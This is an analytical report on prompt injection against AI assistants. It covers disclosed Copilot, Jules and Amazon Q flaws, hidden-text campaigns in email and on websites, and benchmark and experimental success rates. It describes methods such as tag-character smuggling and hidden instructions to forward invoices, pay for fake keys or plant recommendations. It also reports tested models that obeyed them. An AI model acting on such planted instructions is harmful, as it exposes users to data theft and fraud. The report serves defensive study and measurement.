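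But companies usually ask users to resist social engineering by checking what they see, and the calendar showed them nothing suspicious. The false details came from Google's own assistant, which a user has more reason to trust than a stranger's invitation. Google had also accepted the same behaviour in its models as a valid bug the year before. In Jules, an outsider's hidden text made a Google product write and run code. The attacker did not need to deceive the user, who only had to assign a task.

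Google took a related attack more seriously. In July 2025, researcher Marco Figueroa had shown that an email could make Gemini's summary warn the user of a stolen password and give a phone number to call. Google told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method and that defending against prompt injection remained a priority. Like the false meeting link, the false warning works only if the user believes it, so it is hard to see why only the warning should count as prompt injection.

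The argument for leaving the matter to users is also weaker because a simple technical fix exists. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reported that criminals were using tag characters to get phishing emails past filters. In September 2026, after that report, Microsoft advised businesses to normalise emails before an AI assistant reads them, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. Google can do this for Gemini, but users cannot.

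The fix has to cover more than one set of characters. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested a related method that hides text in an emoji. It worked on Gemini at the first attempt and on Grok at the second, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

### Disclosures in 2026

In 2026, the security company Varonis found three major flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Each attack started with a single link that looked harmless.

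The first, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attack required only one click on a genuine Microsoft link, and the attacker kept control even after the user closed the chat. The link contained only the first prompt. Later commands came from the attacker's server, so a detector could not have determined from the link alone what data the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and CyberMaterial reports that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

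SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, affected businesses. Windows Central describes it as a way to steal login codes and sensitive emails, much the same data that Rehberger extracted in 2024. The injected instruction also travelled in a link here, so this was an indirect injection, like the copied website text that Greshake and colleagues describe.

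The third flaw, CoSnitch, became public in August 2026 and again affected Copilot Personal. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis found evidence that anyone had used it before Microsoft fixed it, according to UNU, the United Nations University. Microsoft has fixed each of these flaws, but researchers have kept finding others in the same family of products.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June that researchers at Tenet Security could also trick coding agents into running arbitrary code. On 1 July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered a demonstration against Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. A GitHub project that looked clean could expose a developer to prompt injection, and the possible results included remote control of the computer and stolen credentials.

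Amazon Q version 1.22.0 introduced confirmation for the commands in Rehberger's report. By June 2026, AWS was telling users to move to at least 1.65.0 because of a different flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes how opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files if the user had chosen to trust the project. This did not require a model to read or follow any text, so a prompt-injection detector would not have prevented it.

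### How far a case report goes

A working demonstration shows that an attack was possible against a particular version of a product on a particular date, which is reason enough for a vendor to fix the flaw. It does not establish a success rate, because a demonstration needs only one success. Rehberger mentions that Jules and Amazon Q did not always follow hidden instructions, but he does not report how many attempts he made.

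Such reports also cannot establish how often criminals use an attack. Three days after the EchoLeak advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded EchoLeak's exploitation as "none", and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use. These findings are reassuring but hard for outsiders to check, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft therefore holds much of the relevant evidence. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the victim's computer may have no trace of the theft.

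Summaries of these cases sometimes report a demonstration as an attack. The OECD runs an automated monitor of AI incidents, which carries a notice that its entries do not represent official views. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls Rehberger's work a "realized" attack. Another entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), classifies FireTail's finding as an incident with direct harm, although FireTail had described only its own tests. A count of incidents from such a database would therefore include demonstrations that had no victims.

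A vulnerability report may not show whether a hosted product is still exposed, because vendors can change the product overnight without telling anyone. Rehberger's test of Jules in August 2025 is poor evidence about Jules in late 2026, since Google may have changed both the model and the software around it. Automated records can also continue to list a risk after a flaw is fixed. In November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, the flaw's GCVE record still included a forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities.

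## What has been observed in live email and on the web

Companies that filter email or crawl the web can search real messages and pages for injected instructions, looking for evidence of criminal use that researchers' demonstrations cannot provide. Microsoft searched email passing through its security product Defender for Office 365 using a signature, a rule that flags messages with a certain feature, in this case tag characters outside flag emojis. Before February 2026, the hits were mostly harmless and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages.

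### A surge of tag characters without hidden instructions

The signature flagged about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported that September. The count had also been low on the working days of the previous week, so the end of the weekend does not explain the jump. For the next few weeks, weekday counts stayed between 1 million and 2.37 million, peaking on 26 February.

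Detections of invisible tag characters in email rose about sixtyfold overnight, but researchers who read a sample of the messages found no instructions to an AI assistant. The senders were offering business loans and credit lines, and had put a single tag character inside words such as "funding". The recipient still saw "funding", but a filter searching for that exact word would miss it because the hidden character separated "fun" from "ding". Filters that use a trained model might also struggle with the unfamiliar tokens.

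Some email senders have split words with invisible tag characters so that people would still read the words but software would miss them. This is nearly the reverse of ASCII smuggling, which uses tag characters to hide text from people. Spammers have long split words with zero-width spaces and soft hyphens. Microsoft thinks the senders learned about tag characters from publicity about prompt injection.

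About 96% of the flagged volume came from senders with finance-themed domain names. Microsoft counted 148 such domains on the first day, and the names of the twenty busiest were built from only 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "rocket". Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, and it almost stopped at weekends. By late March, the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and after 15 May little was left. The fraud had started before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them, so the falling count did not mean the campaign was ending.

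The trick seems to have done little to get messages past Microsoft's filters. Other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. If that share also held on the peak day, up to about 23,000 messages would have been caught only by the tag signature or missed entirely. Microsoft does not report how many reached an inbox or whether any recipient lost money. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system gave messages the same verdict with and without the invisible characters. Companies with simpler filters may have caught fewer of the messages.

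The number of hits on a signature is the number of messages with a certain feature, which may not be prompt injections. To count prompt injections, someone has to decode the characters and read the result. The sampled messages from the largest recorded surge of tag characters in email contained no prompt injections.

### An invoice with an instruction for the agent

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed a campaign in which the tag characters did carry an instruction. The company published its account on 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings in detail.

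To a human reader, the emails were ordinary invoice fraud. The sender used the name of a North American cybersecurity company to demand around $88,000, mostly from financial controllers. The emails appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company, included a made-up earlier exchange, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

The email's HTML also contained an instruction for an email agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the target company. The sender had written the instruction in tag characters and styled it as white text one pixel high. Either method would normally hide it from a person, so the styling may have been a precaution against mail programs that display tag characters as boxes.

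This request is modest compared with the data theft researchers have demonstrated. The agent would not have to find secrets or send anything outside the company, so a rule against external recipients would not stop it. But a clerk in accounts payable would receive the invoice from the controller's mailbox, which could make it look approved. The fraud could still succeed if the agent ignored the hidden request, because the controller might believe the visible email.

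Sublime tried the message on several models. According to Trent, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. The models that included the text in a summary had decoded it without obeying it, while those that never mentioned it may or may not have decoded it. The attacker wanted the invoice forwarded, but Trent does not report that any tested model or any company's agent did this. He also does not name the models or say how many responded in each way, so the test cannot provide a success rate.

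Microsoft's signature would presumably have flagged both the loan offers and this invoice, although only the invoice tried to give orders to an agent.

### Text aimed at the filter

Most of what Sublime calls prompt injection looks quite different. In May 2026, Sublime's Bertiger and Wescott described a fake warning about cloud storage that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter at font size zero. An email about health insurance contained a passage from a romance novel, hidden in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would take the harmless text into account and let the message through, but Sublime caught both.

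Neither hidden passage contains an instruction, so neither is a prompt injection by the usual definition. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind of injection that makes headlines at less than 1%, but they don't specify the total. If they mean 1% of the injections they see, most of Sublime's cases might not count under a stricter definition.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the hidden-text tactic in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said, but he could imagine a situation in which it would.

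Some senders hide instructions in an email for the AI filter that scans it. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, which reports findings by the security company StrongestLayer, describes an email sent on 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. The hidden text also included irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check an email's language.

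The purpose of such text is not always clear. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a campaign to steal passwords through a fake shared document. Far below the visible message was small grey text that resembled technical information about the user's open browser tabs, written partly in the voice of an AI assistant. They think it was meant to make a security model treat the text as its own reasoning and overlook the malicious link. That is plausible, but they also allow that part of the text could be a tracking mark. The sender may also have written the email with a browser assistant and accidentally copied in some of the assistant's background text. Sublime flagged the campaign partly because of the hidden text and partly because of ordinary signs of phishing, such as the link's redirects and an unrelated email thread.

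The hidden text in a 2025 phishing campaign against Gmail users closely resembled instructions to a model, but the researcher who examined it cautioned that it might also be noise or a deliberate false trail, as TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reports. Counting prompt injections therefore requires judging intent, even after someone has found and read the text.

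Barracuda, another email security company, reported a campaign in October 2026 that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment and gave the password. If the recipient ignored it, the hidden part could make the assistant's summary present the email as urgent (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email came from a public-sector domain, listed the same address as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score.

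Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text asking the assistant to add a false task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, and an employee who did so would send the next payment to the attacker. The assistant would need permission only to write summaries. Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding instructions: HTML comments, text hidden by styling, zero-width characters and Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The list did not include tag characters. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

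### What crawlers find on websites

An email provider can search only the mail that passes through its systems, but anyone can examine the public web. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The archive covers blogs, forums and comments but very little social media.

Google first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. Most of the pages it found were harmless, and many were articles or research papers about prompt injection. Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify whether the text belonged to the page or seemed out of place, and people checked the results. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A search for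 text addressed to AI agents could well flag this harmless article too.

The injections that remained had different aims. Some website owners wanted to play a prank, such as changing the assistant's tone, and others wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some owners tried to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, including one that was evidently its author's experiment, and several pages with commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to succeed.

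Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. News reports repeated this figure widely, but Google did not publish the number of pages behind it. An increase from 25 pages to 33 would be 32%, as would one from 25,000 to 33,000. The size of the archive may also have affected the figure. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, and Google does not mention correcting for differences in size. The figure is evidence of growing interest, but it does not show how likely a user's agent is to encounter a malicious page.

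Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This suggests that criminals had not yet adopted the researchers' methods on a large scale, at least on public web pages. But the search method may partly explain the result. Searching for well-known phrases works best for crude attacks, and Google acknowledges that it might miss unusual ones. The search would also miss phrases written in tag characters unless they were decoded first.

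The security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. It did see the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The templates could also match because website owners copied the same public example.

Unit 42 gives a more alarming account. It identified 22 techniques that attackers had used on live websites, and in December 2025 it reported a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 describes this as the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but later in the same article it states that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed system.

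In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported tests of models on two malicious websites. The first posed as documentation for a Python library. Off-screen text and data intended for search engines told AI agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and then displayed a fake key. Human developers saw the same payment options, so the scam did not depend on agents alone. The person behind it had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

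Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment without real money. Four of the models paid: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They make up about 15% of the models tested, but this figure doesn't measure how likely an agent visiting the page would be to pay. Most companies would presumably set a spending limit or require approval.

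The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that described the site as the authoritative source. When the models could compare the fake with the genuine site, none accepted it. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler reports this as two models out of 26, but only one model failed in each situation.

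Zscaler also checked the cryptocurrency wallet named on the first site. The wallet had received payments larger than the amount the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Zscaler's claim of "measurable real-world impact" is therefore based on the isolated tests.

### Companies that want a recommendation

Businesses as well as criminals write injected instructions. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence what assistants recommend. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, the instruction could affect its answers weeks later.

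The supplier of cardboard boxes could use such a button to achieve the same result as the sentence in the email. The buyer would click it to save time on a long product page, and the assistant might favour that supplier the next time he asked where to buy boxes. Like the copied website text, this is indirect injection, because the supplier wrote the request. It does not require invisible characters, because the whole request is in the link's address, where the buyer could read it.

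Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some companies only wanted to be cited as a source, while the most aggressive tried to store entire advertising texts in the assistant's memory. Free tools and website plugins for making the buttons were marketed as a way to improve the chance of appearing in AI answers.

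The 50 are different prompts, so they could represent a few hundred emails or many thousands. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence of prompt injection in regular use, because dozens of companies tried the method, they had an obvious motive, and their prompts left little doubt about their purpose.

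### Why attempts are easier to count than successes

Each of these observers counted something different, and most did not publish the total from which their cases came.

| Observer | What it counted | Out of how many | Evidence of success | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, tag characters | Up to 2.37 million flagged messages a day | Total email not given | No injections in the sample | Email security, AI assistants |
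| Sublime, invoice fraud, via Trent | One campaign | Not given | None reported | Email security |
| Sublime, hidden text, via Bertiger and Wescott | Two examples, and a share of "less than 1%" | Not given | Sublime caught both examples | Email security |
| Barracuda, via Mascellino | One campaign and several examples | Not given | None reported | Email security |
| Google | A 32% rise in malicious cases | Two to three billion pages per snapshot | Not tested | AI models and assistants |
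| Unit 42 | 22 techniques on live websites | Pages in its own monitoring data | None confirmed against advertisement checkers | Web and AI security |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | 26 models in its tests | Four models paid in isolation | Cloud security |
| Microsoft, recommendations | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Number of links not given | Varied, not measured | Email security, AI assistants |

Scanners can find attempted prompt injections because the text stays in an email or on a web page. Successful attacks are harder to confirm because they happen inside someone else's assistant. An investigator would need to know that the assistant read the text, what it did next, and whether it would have done the same without it. An email filter has access only to the message, and if it blocks the message, the assistant never reads it. A web crawler can save a malicious page without learning which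 agents visited it.

Even the assistant's records may not show whether an attack worked. If the assistant recommends the box supplier a month after the buyer clicked the button, the reason may be the stored instruction, or it may be that the supplier has the best prices. The buyer could delete the memory and ask again, but only if he suspected something. A fraudulent payment is easier to investigate because it leaves a record, yet Zscaler could not link payments to the scam even though the cryptocurrency wallet was public. Unit 42 rates attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders have little information about which attacks work.

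Who reports the attacks also affects what gets published. A security company mostly learns about attacks that its own product catches, so its examples leave out those that got through, which makes successful attacks look rarer than they are. It also benefits when customers worry about prompt injection, so it has a reason to publicise attempts that had little chance of working, which makes the threat look larger. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

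The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) that prompt injection had so far had only a handful of confirmed victims. The statement is somewhat credible because it does not help Darktrace sell protection, but it covers only victims who noticed and whose cases became known. Microsoft and Google are better placed to look for the others because each runs a large email service and an assistant that reads email. They could compare the messages they flag with what the assistant did after reading them, but none of their three studies does this.

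## Experiments on whether models obey injected and hidden instructions

In an experiment, researchers know what the model read and can see what it did next, information that email filters and web crawlers don't provide. But the researchers also choose the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts, which can greatly affect the result.

### Trivia questions with a hidden instruction

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models obey text that people cannot see. He added a hidden instruction to each of 30 trivia questions, telling the model to reply with a wrong answer. A model that gave only the wrong answer had read the invisible text and obeyed it. Graves did not count a model as obedient if it gave both the correct and the wrong answer.

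He wrote the instructions in two kinds of invisible characters, tag and zero-width. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questions, with and without a tool for running Python code.

Graves also varied how much help the models got. The system prompt either did not mention hidden text, identified the code points that encoded an instruction, or gave the full decoding rules. A fourth version gave the full rules and reworded the hidden instruction as an order to disregard everything that came before. Most combinations produced 90 answers, three for each question. Including control questions with no hidden text, there were 8,308 graded answers.

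| Model | Obeyed without the code tool | Obeyed with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because it lets a model write a short program to convert the hidden characters, instead of having to recognise the letters from their tokens. The obedient answers typically included such a program.

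However, these averages cover all four levels of help, three of which included a hint. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rates were between 0 and 11%. The highest rates occurred only with both the tool and a hint. For example, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every plainly worded instruction in tag characters when it had the tool and the system prompt at least named the code points.

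Graves acknowledges that an attacker who controls only an email or a web page cannot put decoding rules in the system prompt. He treats the results with hints as measuring whether models can decode hidden text, and the results without hints as measuring whether they do it unprompted. Hints are realistic only if the attacker can influence the prompt itself, for instance by writing the description of a tool that an agent loads.

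The coding assistants in Rehberger's reports are closest to the case with a tool and no hint, since they can run code and nobody has told them about hidden text. Graves calls the success rate of 0 to 11% low, but 11% would be useful to an attacker who could plant the same text in many software projects. The study also leaves out Google's models, and Rehberger had found that Gemini 2.5 often followed instructions written in tag characters.

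Which kind of hidden character worked better depended on the model. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the plainly worded instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 obeyed 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters and 100% of those in tag characters. A filter that removed only tag characters would therefore have given GPT-5.2 almost no protection. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenisers treat the characters differently, but he did not inspect the tokenisers.

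When the hidden instruction was reworded as an order to disregard earlier instructions, obedience fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is uneven because every case with the new wording included full decoding rules, while only a third of the others did. Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 therefore obeyed less even though they received the rules more often, which fits Graves's suggestion that their training had taught them to resist such language. Sonnet 4's increase may be due simply to the added decoding rules.

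Graves's automatic grader searched for keywords and sometimes missed them in long answers. Even on the control questions, it marked only 62% to 90% of answers correct, so it may have missed some obedient answers. His paper also gives a ranking with lower rates, such as 47.4% for Sonnet 4, and labels them as results with the tool, but they look more like averages of the results with and without it.

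A wrong trivia answer also harms nobody, and the hidden text was part of the user's own question. A model might be more careful with a request to send money that arrived in a stranger's email.

### How researchers score an agent

A model doesn't need to decode an instruction written in ordinary letters, so tests of visible injection mostly measure whether the model acts on the instruction. Suppose a researcher gives the buyer's email assistant 100 test inboxes, each containing a supplier's email that tells it to confirm a contract renewal. If the assistant sends the confirmation in six of them, the attack success rate is 6%.

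That number is not enough to judge the assistant, because an assistant that refused to open any email would score a perfect 0%. The researcher also measures how often the assistant completes the buyer's own task, first with ordinary emails and then with the attack present. An assistant that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious sentence would do well with the ordinary emails but badly with the attack present, because it would prevent the renewal without giving the buyer a summary.

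AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, helped establish this method. It gave agents simulated tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and reported all three measures: usefulness without an attack, usefulness under attack, and attack success.

Developers have since used automated attacks in training as well as in tests. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic scenarios containing injections written by an automated attacker, and reported fewer successful attacks without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek reported results for one adaptive attack on an email assistant, which tried many versions of an injection and developed the promising ones. It succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had received the training.

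### A shared benchmark for models from 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. An attack succeeds if the agent does serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unwanted payment.

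OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later on 3 September, gives results on almost the same set of 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General blocking filters, none specific to injection | Anthropic |
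| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Same | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Same | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Public version, safeguards unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not specified | OpenAI |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.1% for Fable 5.1, 0.4% for Opus 5 and 0.6% for Fable 5. After 15 attempts, it was between 24% and 53% for most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists. The best models of 2026 are much harder to hijack with known attacks than their competitors were, but the small gaps near the top of the table mean less because the safeguards and sets of attacks differed. Google's only entry is a result that a competitor published. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so its figures are also one version behind.

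How vulnerable a model appears depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier version of this benchmark. Gray Swan's competitions then produced more material, and Anthropic's September results include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The rate for the same model rose to 4.8%, more than double the earlier figure, though some of the increase could come from other changes to the test.

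Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because targeted models tend to do worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 did not face attacks written specifically to beat it, which a determined attacker would write.

GPT-6 Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct ones. The tests came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra had therefore been trained against similar attacks, so the Gray Swan figure is probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones.

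OpenAI also tested injected instructions that appear to come from other AI agents. The model had a browsing task and could find a simulated message board with posts that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

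### How a small success rate adds up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an injected instruction works on the buyer's assistant 1% of the time. The supplier then has a 9.6% chance of at least one success with 10 emails, and a 63% chance with 100.

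Attack attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will succeed. Opus 5's results on the Gray Swan benchmark roughly fit this pattern. With a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, independent attacks would have about a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and the reported figure was 4.8%.

Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can give badly wrong estimates. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. It was actually 78.6% after 200 attempts, and 57.1% after 200 with safeguards on.

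The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success in eight of ten scenarios and no chance in the other two, the average success rate is 20%, but the attacker can never succeed in more than 80% of the scenarios, however many attempts they make. The formula would then be too pessimistic for a company whose application resembles one of the two resistant scenarios, and too optimistic for a company whose application resembles one of the other eight, because it assumes a 20% chance per attempt instead of 25%.

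An attacker can also send one email to many people. If an instruction works on 0.1% of assistants, a thousand copies produce one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But a thousand assistants built on the same model may well react to the email in the same way, so a campaign might fail everywhere or succeed in many inboxes at once.

### Attackers that adapt to the target

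Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade practises on the same scenarios later used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have that advantage, since they do not know the details of their target and repeated attempts may expose them. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks it had developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario.

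The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column inspect what the agent reads, and in the browser test they also check its actions.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded, and scenarios with at least one success, safeguards off | The same, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
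| Operating a computer by screen | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

An attacker that had practised on the 40 coding scenarios thus succeeded in 38 of them against a model with a 1.0% rate on the shared benchmark. The effect of the attacker is even clearer in the results for Opus 5. With extended reasoning on and safeguards off, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger version in 90.93%, using the same scenarios and number of attempts.

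These results also make it hard to say which kind of work is safest. On the shared benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest at operating a computer by screen, where the attack success rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. With Shade, coding was the weaker of the two. VentureBeat had reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do against a stronger attacker.

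Safeguards cut the success rate in both coding tests by more than three quarters, but the stronger version of Shade still found at least one successful attack in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The lower rate would help a company more if it can detect and block attackers after a few failures than if it lets them keep trying indefinitely.

The most encouraging result came from the browser test, where none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the uncertainty is larger because they came from only 110 scenarios. The Decoder had also reported no successes against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.09% of attempts without the safeguards and in none with them, so the zero reflects the product with its safeguards more than the model itself.

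Part of Fable 5.1's weakness came from a different safety measure. When a filter detects possible misuse for hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks occurred in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may partly reflect which requests the filter passed on, but users get the whole system, including the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

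### When a document's content is itself an instruction

In two small experiments from late 2026, testers hid text in a document and asked their assistants an ordinary question about it. Neither experiment involved repeated attacks.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a fake council web page about bin collections. He hid five instructions in its code and formatting and left a sixth visible. The instructions were for AI assistants to email his configuration files to an outside address, run a command and tell him that a £52 subscription was free, among other things. He then asked his own home system of AI agents about the bins in three ways. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two instructions, and the other four reached the model. The model answered the question correctly each time, listed the four as untrusted text and did nothing else.

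Three runs are too few to establish a low success rate, and Saxton does not rely on the result. He writes that the next page will have different wording and that a model's choice to refuse is not a control.

Most of his instructions had nothing to do with bins, which probably made them easier to recognise. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried something closer to the task. He made an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for a complete worked answer sheet. A second version looked the same on the page, but the text that software extracts from the PDF also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. It included instructions for the assistant to identify its provider and version, produce a cryptographic signature and include a line from *The Shining*.

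Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth problem. Claude explained that the problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex solved it although it said it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Neither assistant added a sixth answer when given the original quiz. Howard ran each version only once with each assistant, so the four answer sheets show that an assistant can solve a problem missing from the printed page, but are too few to estimate how often this happens.

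The assistants did not obviously make a mistake. Every question in a quiz is an instruction to solve or simplify something, and the user had asked for answers to all of them. An assistant that refused every instruction in the document could not have answered the quiz. If a printing error had left the sixth problem off the page, a teacher would probably have wanted the answer. Howard objects that the user had authorised an answer sheet for a quiz that had five questions to any human reader, and that hidden text had enlarged the job.

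The formal definition by Liu and colleagues does not settle whether solving the sixth problem counts as a successful attack, because the data here consists of instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow. A test designer would have to decide this in advance, and two reasonable designers could reach opposite results from the same answers.

Barracuda's invoice, which hides a request to change a supplier's payment details, works much like the extra algebra problem, though the algebra problem is harmless. If an employee asks an assistant to list the tasks in the invoice, the false task looks like one more item on the list. Both assistants in Howard's experiment did tell the user that the sixth problem was not on the printed page. A similar note next to the payment task would give the employee a reason to call the supplier before changing anything.

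## How detectors inspect prompts and retrieved content

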